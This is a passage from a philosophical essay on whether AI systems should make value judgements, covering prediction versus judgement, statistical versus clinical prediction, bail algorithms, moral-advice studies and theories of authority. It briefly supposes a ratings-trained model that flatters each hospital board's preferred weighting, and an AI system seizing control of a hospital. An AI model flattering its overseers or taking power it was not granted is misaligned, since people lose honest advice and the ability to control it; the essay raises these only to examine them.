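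They give the example of a bank that must decide whether to approve a card payment. Say a system puts the chance of fraud at 20%, and approving a fraudulent payment would cost the bank £200. The expected cost of approving is then £40. If refusing an honest customer costs £20, the expected cost of refusing is £16, and the bank should refuse. If an offended customer costs it £100, refusing costs £80 on average, and it should approve. The prediction is the same both times. (Philosophers discuss this dependence on the costs of error under the name of inductive risk.)

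The full model has two possible situations, a safe action whose payoff everyone knows, and a risky action whose payoff nobody knows until they have thought about it. In an invented example, a patient has one of two equally likely illnesses. Tablets are worth 6 to her in either case. An operation would cure her but damage her voice, in a different way for each illness. The operation is worth either 10 or 0 to her, depending on how much she would mind the damage. Before she thinks about it, the two values are equally likely for each illness, and working out the value for one tells her nothing about the other.

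| | Illness A | Illness B |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 6 | 6 |
| Operation | 10 or 0 | 10 or 0 |

If she doesn't think about it at all, the operation is worth 5 on average, so she takes the tablets. Without judgement, even a perfect prediction of her illness is worth nothing to her, because the operation is still worth 5 on average whichever illness she has.

Now suppose she can think about it instantly and without effort. With a diagnosis, she considers only the illness she has. Half the time she finds that the operation is worth 10, and otherwise she takes the tablets, which are worth 6, so her average is 8. Without a diagnosis, she has to consider both illnesses, and she should have the operation only if it is worth 10 for both. That happens a quarter of the time, so her average is 7.

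In the model, though, thinking delays the decision, and delay reduces her eventual payoff. The next table gives her best average result for different sizes of this reduction.

| Share of the payoff left after thinking about one illness | Best result without a diagnosis | Best result with a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 80% | 6.00 | 6.40 |
| 90% | 6.08 | 7.20 |
| 95% | 6.46 | 7.60 |
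| 100% | 7.00 | 8.00 |

At 70%, thinking isn't worth the effort, so she takes the tablets at once. Between 80% and 90%, judging faster gains her 0.08 without a diagnosis and 0.80 with one. In this range, readily available prediction makes good judgement more valuable, because she no longer wastes thought on an illness she doesn't have.

Between 95% and 100% the effect reverses. Becoming quicker gains her 0.54 without a diagnosis and 0.40 with one. Judgement now takes so little time that, without a diagnosis, she is willing to think about both illnesses, so extra speed can help her twice. With a diagnosis, she has only one to think about. Her judgement still helps her more with a diagnosis than without one, but improving it further gains her less when she has one. Agrawal and colleagues summarise their result by saying that prediction and judgement are generally complements if judgement is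 "not too difficult". Their proof also shows that the two become substitutes once judgement is easy enough to apply to every situation in advance.

Advances in prediction can reduce the need for human judgement in a second way. Agrawal and colleagues argue that self-driving cars became possible because people already knew what a car should do in most situations and could program it, so the car only had to recognise which situation it was in. They speculate that machines will handle both the common situations, where the right action is known, and the most obscure ones, where nobody can do better than follow a default rule. People would judge the cases in between. Better prediction creates more of these cases, but it also gives developers more human judgements to study and perhaps program.

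This view assumes that only people can find the payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues defended this assumption in 2019 by arguing that no AI system could yet work out a person's utility function, the numbers that represent how strongly she prefers each outcome. That defence is weaker now that developers train language models on people's stated preferences. How much a patient would mind losing her voice is a fact about her, and a system might predict it from what she and others like her have said. The board's weight of 1.5 is harder to treat this way, because even if a forecast or a survey showed what weight people would choose, someone would still have to decide whether to adopt it. The model therefore fits best where people already have the ends in mind and the task is only to find out what they are.

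### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system of government on these lines, called futarchy. In Hanson's *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet in markets on which policies would raise it. A proposal becomes law if market prices clearly imply that it would raise expected welfare. The speculators do the job that the machine does in the hospital, and AI systems could trade alongside them without any change to the rule.

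Suppose a parliament is considering a new railway. In two separate markets, traders buy and sell an asset that will pay out in proportion to national welfare in ten years' time. The organisers cancel every trade in the first market if parliament rejects the railway, and every trade in the second if it accepts. If the price settles at 104 in the first market and 101 in the second, traders expect the railway to raise welfare by 3 points, and it goes ahead.

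Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, bases the case on the assumptions that democracies fail mainly because they don't gather enough of the available information, that betting markets gather it better than any other institution, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable. He has good evidence that markets forecast well. For example, they came closer than major opinion polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. The third assumption, which the values side of the case depends on, is less secure. Most people can tell that Sweden is better off than Ethiopia, to use his example, but a law usually changes a nation's welfare by much less than the difference between those two countries.

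The main objection came from the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, who thought a legislature might define welfare badly. Hanson had already conceded, in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, that an explicit measure would pull decisions away from the values people express case by case. But he replied that those judgements contain errors too. He compared them to scattered points on a graph, with the welfare measure as a curve drawn through them. The more error in the points, the simpler the curve should be, so a fairly crude formula might represent people's values better than their verdicts on each case do.

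This is a good reply if people's errors are random, because a formula will smooth them out, but it is much weaker if the formula leaves something out. If the welfare measure ignores noise, for example, the market will approve every profitable airport that keeps a town awake, and the better traders are at finding ways to raise the measure, the more such proposals they will find. Hanson would include every factor that makes a substantial difference, even if nobody can measure it precisely, but legislators can only include factors they have thought of.

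A footnote in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* describes a way round this, which Hanson credits to Peter McCluskey. Instead of representatives writing the formula, speculators would bet on which of several proposed formulas would best match judgements made later by the representatives or a jury. Those judgements would cover a random sample of hypothetical choices between national outcomes. The final decision would therefore still rest on case-by-case judgement. Finding a statement of people's values would also become a prediction task, which is a step towards letting machines do it.

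### Where Schneier and Palfrey draw the line

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes decisions based on facts from decisions based on judgement. He thinks anyone would choose an AI system over a doctor if it were better at telling whether a tumour is cancerous. Immigration policy has no single right answer and depends on what a society values, so he expects people to keep making those decisions. Once people have worked out the rules, machines might apply them and "kick the hard cases back to us".

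To send the right hard cases back to people, a machine would need some of the judgement that Schneier reserves for them. A case may be hard because the rule gives a clear answer that a decent person would refuse to act on, and a machine that only applies the rule will not flag such a case.

John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, made a similar distinction in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer* (November 2026). He accepts that machines now produce new knowledge, but describes AI's greatest skill as recognising patterns and says that it cannot decide "which outcomes are worth pursuing". He gives three examples of questions that people can't outsource: which policies can reduce political polarisation, how to balance surveillance against civil liberty, and what justice requires of a society with deepening inequality.

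The first of these is out of place, because once people have agreed that they want less polarisation, finding policies to reduce it is a question about means, which the division of labour would give to the machine. Palfrey's reluctance makes more sense given his other argument, that democracy needs citizens to take part in working things out. If so, even a correct answer from a machine could do harm by discouraging people from taking part. That applies to means as much as to ends, so the argument doesn't support a line between them. It is still a better argument than the one from pattern recognition, which by itself doesn't show what a system that recognises patterns can't do.

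### What people would have to state in advance

The division of labour works only if people can state their ends before anyone chooses the means, and often they can't. A couple who asked their architect for three bedrooms may see from the drawings that the third would block the evening sun from the kitchen, and decide they would rather have the sun. They discover what they want by seeing what they would have to give up, not by correcting a factual mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether this is reasoning about ends or merely noticing a desire. In practice, the architect redraws the plans and the couple look again, and an AI system could work with people in the same way. This is manageable for a house, but people can't review each decision this way when a bank approves thousands of payments an hour.

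People's statement of the ends also has to be complete enough for someone else to act on. Simon warned in 1947 that means are seldom neutral in value. His example was Prohibition in the United States, where the end was temperance, but the means raised so many questions about personal liberty and police methods that these came to matter more than the drinking. A legislature that specified only the end "reduce drinking" would have left those questions to whoever chose the means.

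Having a person give final approval helps only if that person can see what the choice of means involved. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how this can go wrong in a company. A system summarises an analysis, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves it. Each does a competent job, but an important assumption is lost along the way. Hill has not yet tested this theory. If it is right, an executive could set the ends and approve a plan without knowing that it sacrifices one of them.

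If McDowell is right about uncodifiability, no statement of ends can be complete. This does not refute the view, because many tasks need only a rough statement. Even so, a courier whose employer asks for the quickest route through forty addresses knows without being told not to drive across a playground. An AI system in the same job needs either a complete list of things to avoid, which nobody can write, or its own sense of what its employer and everyone else on the road would mind. If it relies on its own sense, it is already making small value judgements.

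## The view that value judgement is another task machines can learn

If the courier's AI system has to make small value judgements anyway, it might learn to make them well, and people who hold the third position see no reason why it should stop at small ones. At a 2017 conference on the economics of AI, several speakers said that judging what outcomes are worth would remain a human task. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said he didn't see why. He argued that people are inconsistent, so a program that had learned from enough of a person's choices would choose better on that person's behalf by leaving out the inconsistency.

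His evidence came from psychology. Experts had said that nobody could reduce their judgement to a procedure, but simple procedures then did at least as well as the experts. His argument therefore doesn't need to infer that machines can learn value judgement from their success at proofs.

### Formulas against experts

The evidence starts with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. Meehl distinguished collecting information about a person from combining it into a prediction, and asked who should do the combining. Grove and Meehl define two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person thinks over the file informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure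 turns the file into a prediction. The mechanical method can still use a psychologist's impression of a patient if somebody records it as a number. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

William Grove and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), using 136 studies that predicted people's health or behaviour by both methods. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In many studies, neither method was clearly better. The clinicians' experience made no difference, and they did relatively worse when they had interview data. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later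 review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found a modest advantage for statistical methods ("somewhat greater accuracy").

Meehl knew that a formula can miss something obvious. A formula might correctly give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema one evening, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg that morning should ignore the prediction. McDowell finds this kind of gap in every set of moral rules. However, experts tend to see such exceptions where there are none.

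Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, reported in 1979 that a formula copied from an expert's predictions predicted real outcomes better than the expert did. Researchers had fitted a simple weighted sum to the expert's past predictions and used it in place of the expert. The sum contained nothing the expert didn't already know, and nobody had adjusted it to fit the real outcomes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* also compared these copies with even cruder formulas. The table gives average correlations with the real outcome, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is useless.

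| Prediction task | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings of Oregon students, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

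The weights were random in size but not in direction, so a better test score always counted in a student's favour. Formulas with these random weights did about as well as the formulas that copied the experts. The copies' success therefore owed little to how well the experts weighted the facts, since almost any weights worked if the formula applied them every time.

People still had to decide what to measure. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings didn't predict how long patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did. The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout concluded that experts should sometimes hand over their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve".

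### Noise

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein built a wider argument on inconsistency. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. In one survey they cite, 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary offenders. The judges were unanimous on whether to send the offender to prison in only three cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average.

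Some of this disagreement looks like error whatever one thinks about punishment. Suppose three judges would give the same offender 2, 4 and 9 years, an average of 5, and call the right sentence *T*. The average of the judges' squared errors is then:

(5 − *T*)² + 8.67

The average squared error is 8.67 if *T* is 5 and 12.67 if *T* is 3. In both cases, 8.67 of the error comes from the spread of the three sentences around their average, and giving every such offender 5 years removes that part. A lenient critic and a severe one should therefore both prefer the uniform sentence.

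The argument depends partly on values. It relies on the assumptions that the case has one right sentence and that one large mistake is at least as bad as several small ones that add up to it. Someone who cared only about how many offenders got exactly the right sentence might prefer the judges' differing sentences to their average, because if *T* is 2, one judge in three gets it right, while the average is always wrong. Most people would still accept the assumption about large mistakes, and an offender who gets 9 years because of which judge was on the rota has good reason to complain.

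Consistency doesn't reduce the other term, (5 − *T*)², which is the larger limit. If all three judges are too hard on poor defendants, a machine that reproduces their average will be too hard on poor defendants every time.

### The bail study and what came after it

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a released defendant would fail to return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program to predict that risk from the defendant's record. In their simulation, releasing people in order of predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" in the New York figures mostly means missing a court date, so the 24.7% reduction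 is less dramatic than it sounds, but violent crime also fell in the simulation.

Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so an earlier version of the paper, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), compares lenient and strict judges, who received cases more or less at random. Strict judges picked their additional detainees from the whole range of risk, when they ought to have jailed the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge would release. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated most dangerous, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court.

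The researchers also repeated Dawes's experiment. They trained a second program to predict what judges would decide, and released defendants in the order of its predictions. The program did much better than the judges. Judges could see things missing from the data, such as a defendant's manner, but on the whole these misled them.

Kleinberg and his colleagues were careful not to claim too much. They chose bail because the law had already reduced the goal to something a program could predict. A sentencing judge also considers deterrence, retribution and remorse, which their data didn't measure, and they wrote that it would be "foolish" to claim better sentencing based on better predictions of reoffending. Out of the same caution, they checked racial disparities and found that their rule could reduce those too, although measures of fairness can conflict.

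Later work supports part of the result and complicates the rest. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) tests whether accurate predictions, combined with judges' own preferences, could explain their choices. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The others may predict well, or they may make mistakes that the test can't distinguish from unusual preferences.

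In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their interventions were no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. Some people can therefore recognise when an algorithm has missed something important, but most who think they have spotted such a case are wrong.

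*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in some cases but not in others. The recommendations didn't improve the judge's decisions. Following the tool alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made unaided, and so would following a large language model. The tool used a few facts about age and criminal history and was much simpler than the New York program, so the trial doesn't refute the simulation, but it does show that a gain calculated from old records may not appear when a court installs an actual system.

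The tool did badly partly because it was harsh, recommending cash bail for people who would have committed no offence if released without it. In scoring mistakes, Ben-Michael and colleagues give releasing someone who then offends a weight of 1. Someone has to choose the weight for needless bail, as the hospital's board had to choose its 1.5.

The economist Alex Albright points out that a recommendation goes beyond a prediction because somebody must first decide how much risk is acceptable. Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One likely explanation is that a judge who followed the algorithm would take less of the blame if things went wrong, a concern Weizenbaum had in 1972.

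### From predicting outcomes to weighing them

Every study in Dawes's table had an outcome, such as a diagnosis or a year's grades, that the researchers had chosen before the comparison began. Kahneman's program, which would make a person's choices for her, has no such outcome to check against. If a woman takes the well-paid job one year and the interesting one the next, a formula fitted to both choices will be more consistent than she is. But she may have chosen differently because she learned something, in which case the formula preserves a mistake she has already corrected.

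Dawes recommended formulas for questions of value. In 1970 he proposed a points system for allocating fellowship cuts at his university, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted one, because it had found cuts based on intuition politically and ethically impossible. This is a fair point in favour of formulas, which at least apply the same standard to everybody, but it doesn't show that the committee chose the right points system.

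His best example is a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a new bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and they named stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each factor should count, so the researchers counted them equally. The bullet with the highest score was better than the existing one in every respect, and the city council accepted it.

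Equal weights had little to do with why that bullet beat the old one, because it was better on both stopping power and harm and would have won with any weights. They mattered in choosing among the best bullets. Dawes mentions in a footnote that eight were left after discarding every bullet that another matched or beat on both measures. Among those eight, a bullet with more stopping power also did more harm.

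Crude weights work for prediction because, in the cases Dawes studied, changing them hardly changes the answer. He gives the example of two unrelated measures, *X* and *Y*. A score that counts *Y* double, *X* + 2*Y*, has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts *X* double, 2*X* + *Y*. He adds that this holds as long as the measures don't pull against each other. If they have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, the correlation between the two scores is:

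(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

When *r* is −0.5, this falls to 0.50, and when *r* is −0.8, it is zero, so knowing one score doesn't help predict the other. Hard choices between values are often like this, because people have already ruled out the options that were worse in every respect. Good students tend to have both good grades and good test scores, so almost any sensible weights will rank them highly. But for the hospital's two patients, raising the weight from 1.2 to 1.3 changes who gets the treatment. The evidence that weights seldom matter comes from problems unlike the ones where people most need help choosing weights.

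### The artificial moral adviser

When there is no outcome to check, optimists can also define good judgement using ideal-observer theories, which hold that an act is right if an ideally placed observer would approve of it. In a 1952 article, the philosopher Roderick Firth described this observer as someone who knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, unmoved by particular passions, consistent, and otherwise a normal human being. Nobody meets this standard, but a machine might come closer than a person in several respects, since it can read more, doesn't get tired and has no relatives who could benefit from its decisions.

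Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu built on the idea in "The Artificial Moral Advisor" (2018). They proposed a program that would learn a user's moral principles, gather the relevant facts, and recommend what those principles require. Someone who cared about factory conditions and carbon emissions could ask it where to buy a shirt. It would spot when she was inconsistent or had overlooked something, but she could ignore its advice.

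This proposal is more modest than it first appears, because the adviser takes each user's principles as given, whereas Firth's observer settles what is right for everyone. That puts it close to the view that people should set the ends. The adviser would still need some judgement of its own. If decent factory conditions mean higher emissions, and the user has never said which matters more, the adviser must ask her or guess.

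Firth's last condition, that the observer be otherwise normal, also poses a problem for a machine that goes further and replaces the user's principles. He included it because the observer's approval was meant to be a human reaction, free of ignorance and bias. A program could try to predict that reaction, but no such observer exists to provide examples of its verdicts. Developers can instead collect the approval of ordinary people, and experiments show that language models are good at winning it.

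### What high ratings measure

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 American adults to read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had written one passage in each pair, and the other was the best of 68 undergraduates' answers. Participants compared the passages on ten qualities before learning that a computer had written any of them, and only seven participants guessed that one had.

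Participants preferred GPT-4's passages overall. They rated the author of those passages as more virtuous, fair, trustworthy and intelligent, and agreed with it more often, but saw no difference in compassion. The effect size was large (*r* = 0.64), though it mostly reflects how many participants leaned the same way. The preference itself was smaller, with a median score of 1.4 on a scale from −10 (choosing the student's passage in all ten pairs) to 10 (choosing GPT-4's in all ten).

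Danica Dillion and colleagues made a tougher comparison in "AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise" (2025). In their first study, 501 Americans rated moral explanations by an older OpenAI model above those of a representative sample of other Americans. In the second, 900 people compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with the answers in "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

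These results are evidence against the view that people can tell when moral advice comes from something that doesn't understand it, but weaker evidence that the advice was good. The acts in Aharoni's study included robbing someone at gunpoint and eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. Hardly anyone needs advice about these, so participants were comparing explanations rather than verdicts on hard cases. GPT-4's passages were also about a quarter longer on average. The dilemmas in Dillion's study were harder, but participants still judged the advice by reading it rather than by what happened to anyone who followed it.

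People can also approve of advice because of how it is delivered. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes how emotional language and expressed confidence lead people to see a language model as more human-like, particularly when it gives moral advice. Since a model's training depends partly on people's ratings, it may learn to sound wise faster than it learns to make wise judgements. For example, an adviser that told each hospital board that the weight it already favoured was the thoughtful choice would get excellent ratings from every board.

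### Whether human judges have better credentials

Holders of this position can fairly reply that people trust human judges on no better evidence. Nobody has checked Appiah's advice against a list of correct answers. He has his column because editors and readers approve of his reasoning. Human ethicists have no credentials unless such approval counts for something, and if it does, GPT-4o has earned some too. Where researchers have been able to check human judges, the results have often been poor. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the release decisions themselves and not from differences in risk.

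The reply succeeds against people who apply a double standard, demanding that a machine prove its moral judgement while asking nothing of the committee it would replace. But showing that the committee's credentials are poor doesn't improve the machine's, and may only mean that the hospital should trust both less.

People also have some evidence about human judges that the rating studies don't provide. A doctor who has sat on an ethics committee for ten years has defended her views to colleagues who disagreed, and has met the families afterwards. Her mistakes will also partly differ from those of other doctors on the committee, and when they disagree, everyone can see that a case is hard. Kahneman and his co-authors are right that such disagreement does harm, but a hospital system that used one model everywhere would lose this sign of difficulty and repeat the model's mistakes in every ward.

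Machines have the advantage of being much easier to examine than people. A researcher can give a language model the same case a thousand times in an afternoon, changing only the defendant's name, which nobody could do with a sitting judge. Researchers already grade models' moral reasoning directly with tests such as MoReBench. A hospital could go further by having its committee and a model decide the same past cases separately, then asking patients, families and staff to review both sets of decisions without knowing which was which. The results would be far better evidence of the model's value judgement than its record in mathematics. But if the reviewers disagreed about whether an extra year of life should count for more when it goes to the worse-off patient, the hospital would have no agreed right answer for marking either the committee or the model.

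## The view that good judgement does not confer the right to decide

The fourth position doesn't need an agreed right answer. Its holders can accept that the hospital's system always finds the best weight and still deny that this gives it the right to impose that weight on the two patients. Weizenbaum's view that people ought not to give computers certain tasks is similar, but he objected to the basis of a computer's decisions. The fourth position would apply equally to a wise person whom nobody had appointed.

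The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes two kinds of authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, gives people a reason to believe something. A practical authority, such as a legislature setting a speed limit, gives them a reason to act, and usually a duty they didn't have before. A long record of correct proofs could make an AI system a theoretical authority on mathematics. It is much less clear how being right, about mathematics or anything else, could make it a practical authority.

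### Estlund's objection

The last step of the argument for AI judgement infers a right to decide from good judgement about values. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls this kind of step the expert/boss fallacy. He replies to anyone who claims power on the grounds that they are right, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that political decisions can be good or bad, and that some people judge them better than others, but he thinks this leaves open who should rule.

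A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians illustrates the point with a dietitian who knows better than her in-law what that person should eat. Ignoring her advice may be foolish, but her knowledge doesn't give her the right to decide what anyone else eats.

Estlund argues that a doctor's right to treat patients comes mainly from their consent, so he does not accept the fact that patients let doctors decide as a counterexample. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if she is certain, and correct, that the patient needs the operation.

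Governments can't give the same answer, because most people never consented to the government they live under. Estlund therefore looks at what people can reasonably doubt. Suppose one religion is true and its leaders know how everyone should live. An atheist who doesn't recognise them as experts would still have a fair complaint if they ruled her on the basis of their doctrine. He concludes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. The views of people who think their race has a right to rule others don't qualify, but many mistaken views do.

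Suppose the hospital's flawless system refuses to treat Patient B because it weights A's years at 1.5. B believes everyone's years count equally, which is hardly a crazy or vicious view. If the hospital tells her the system is always right about such things, it appeals to a standard she rejects. She would have no such complaint about a proof, because a program can check it regardless of her values. Estlund's requirement is therefore hardest to meet for value judgements, where a record on formal tasks is also least informative.

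In an online debate with Estlund, the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists with the power to review laws would. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), and said that some bosses do have a good answer to his question, although "because I know best" isn't one. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that knowing best seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought that Estlund's test of general acceptability came very close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

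Caplan has a point, since reasonable people doubt majority rule too, and a strict test might leave nobody with authority. Estlund defends democracy on the grounds that it gives better results than chance, in a way that qualified people can accept. He argues that fairness alone wouldn't be enough, because tossing a coin is also fair and nobody would choose laws that way.

Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A properly reached verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the truth. If a jury acquits a guilty man, a neighbour who knows that he did it still has no right to lock him up. An AI system that overrode the jury would be in the neighbour's position, even if it had never made a mistake. But Estlund's account doesn't permanently rule out AI authority, because a system could gain authority as part of a procedure that all qualified people could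 accept.

### Raz's route from competence to authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that competence could sometimes give someone authority over others. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he considers how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His solution rests on the normal justification thesis, according to which a directive has authority over a person if she is likely to conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following the directive than by acting on those reasons directly. A good authority serves people by helping them do what they already had reason to do.

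For Raz, an authority's directive replaces the person's own assessment of those reasons rather than being one more thing to weigh. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs in each of 100 cases. Alone she would pick the better drug 70 times, and an AI system would pick it 90 times. They disagree in 34 cases, of which the system is right in 27 and the doctor in 7. If she always follows the system, she gets 90 right. If she treats its answer as one consideration among others, and follows it in a random half of their disagreements, she gets about 80 right. She can do better than 90 only by recognising some of the 7 cases where the system is wrong. In the bail research by Angelova and colleagues, only about one judge in ten beat the algorithm.

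On Raz's account, competence can therefore confer authority, but that authority varies by person and by subject. The system has authority over this doctor but not over a colleague who does better without it, and it may have authority over both of them about drugs and over neither about surgery.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that the thesis grants authority too widely. A client might do better by following her financial adviser's instructions, but she doesn't have to answer to the adviser if she ignores them. Raz replied that someone can have a duty to follow a directive without owing that duty to whoever gave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests he could also say that the adviser's instructions apply only if the client wants to pursue the financial goal they serve.

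Thomas Christiano describes a harder case for Raz. George opposes the Nazis but accepts a job they offer him running a chemical weapons factory, because he knows he will run it worse than anyone else would. Since obeying their orders is his best way of slowing production, Raz's thesis seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him. One response is that authority can exist only within a reasonably just arrangement. On that view, an AI system that seized control of a hospital wouldn't acquire authority by running the wards well.

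People also have to be able to tell who the expert is. Daniel Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that an expert's authority exists to make up for other people's unreliability. It can't do that if identifying what the expert requires is as hard for them as answering the original question. The doctor can compare the system's choice of drugs with what happened to patients, but she would have to judge the weight herself to confirm that 1.5 is right. The system's success in mathematics would help her only if it were a good sign of reliability about values, which is in dispute.

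### Which decisions pass both tests

Raz added an independence condition, because on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. A team of government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, but it is still better that he chooses them himself. The same may be true of choosing a present for his mother.

An AI decision therefore has to pass two tests. The table applies them to five examples.

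| Decision | Would people follow their own reasons better by obeying the system? | Is deciding well more important than deciding for oneself? |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart aircraft should fly near an airport | Yes, if the system has fewer near misses than human controllers | Yes |
| How much tax is due under published rates | Yes, and anyone can check the result | Yes |
| Whom to have as a friend | Possibly | No |
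| Which of two patients gets a scarce treatment | Hard to show while people disagree about the weight | Disputed |
| How many years a robber should spend in prison | Hard to show while people disagree about what punishment is for | Disputed |

The first two decisions pass easily. People who want machines to find the means would also hand over these two, but the two ways of dividing decisions don't always agree. For example, choosing a present may be mostly a matter of predicting what someone will like, but it can still fail the independence condition.

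The treatment decision raises the question of whose independence matters, because the hospital's board would make it in any case, not either patient. The condition might protect the wider community's interest in setting its own priorities. The political philosopher Anna Stilz argues that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities. She uses this to explain why it would be wrong for one state to annex another's territory, even if it then governed the people there justly. If she is right, a town could object to a weight it had no part in choosing, even if the weight was excellent.

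### Appointing a machine

People often accept the authority of someone who isn't the best judge. A tax inspector may demand payment even if the accountant next door knows the law better, because the inspector holds the office. Viehoff distinguishes two ways expertise might matter. It might be the reason people must obey the expert, though he thinks it normally fails to create this duty in politics. Or it might be a reason to give the expert an office whose authority has some other basis. He doesn't think experts have a claim to such offices, but he thinks voters and the designers of institutions may take expertise into account.

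The best reply to Estlund's objection is that people can delegate authority to an AI system. A legislature could create an office for allocating scarce treatments and appoint one to it. The system's authority would then come from the law, and its good judgement would be a reason for appointing it. Private parties can delegate too, as when two companies agree in advance to let a system settle any dispute between them.

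Such consent has limits. David Hume compared people who remain in the country where they were born to a man carried onto a ship while he slept. His staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority, because he would have to jump into the sea to leave. A patient who signs a form accepting the system's decision, at the only hospital within a hundred miles, is in much the same position. John Locke held that nobody can consent to a power to enslave or destroy them. One patient's consent also can't bind the other.

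So a flawless AI judge lacks authority only until someone with the power to appoint it does so. There are still three reasons to think that nobody should appoint it to make certain decisions.

### Answering to the people affected

People affected by a decision can normally ask an official for her reasons, complain about them, and sometimes have her removed. An AI system can produce an explanation, but it has no career or reputation to lose. A hospital that uses such a system could partly solve this by having its board answer for the system's decisions, as a minister answers for thousands of decisions she never saw. This works only if the board can be penalised for the system's mistakes and can't excuse itself by saying it followed the software.

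In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that someone facing life in prison deserves to have the decision made and communicated by a person who appreciates what it will mean for a human life. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and thinks the defendant would deserve it even if human experts agreed with every decision an AI system made. Part of her reason is that a human judge is vulnerable in the same ways as the defendant, which no AI system is. Her argument concerns people who already have duties to each other, such as a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient.

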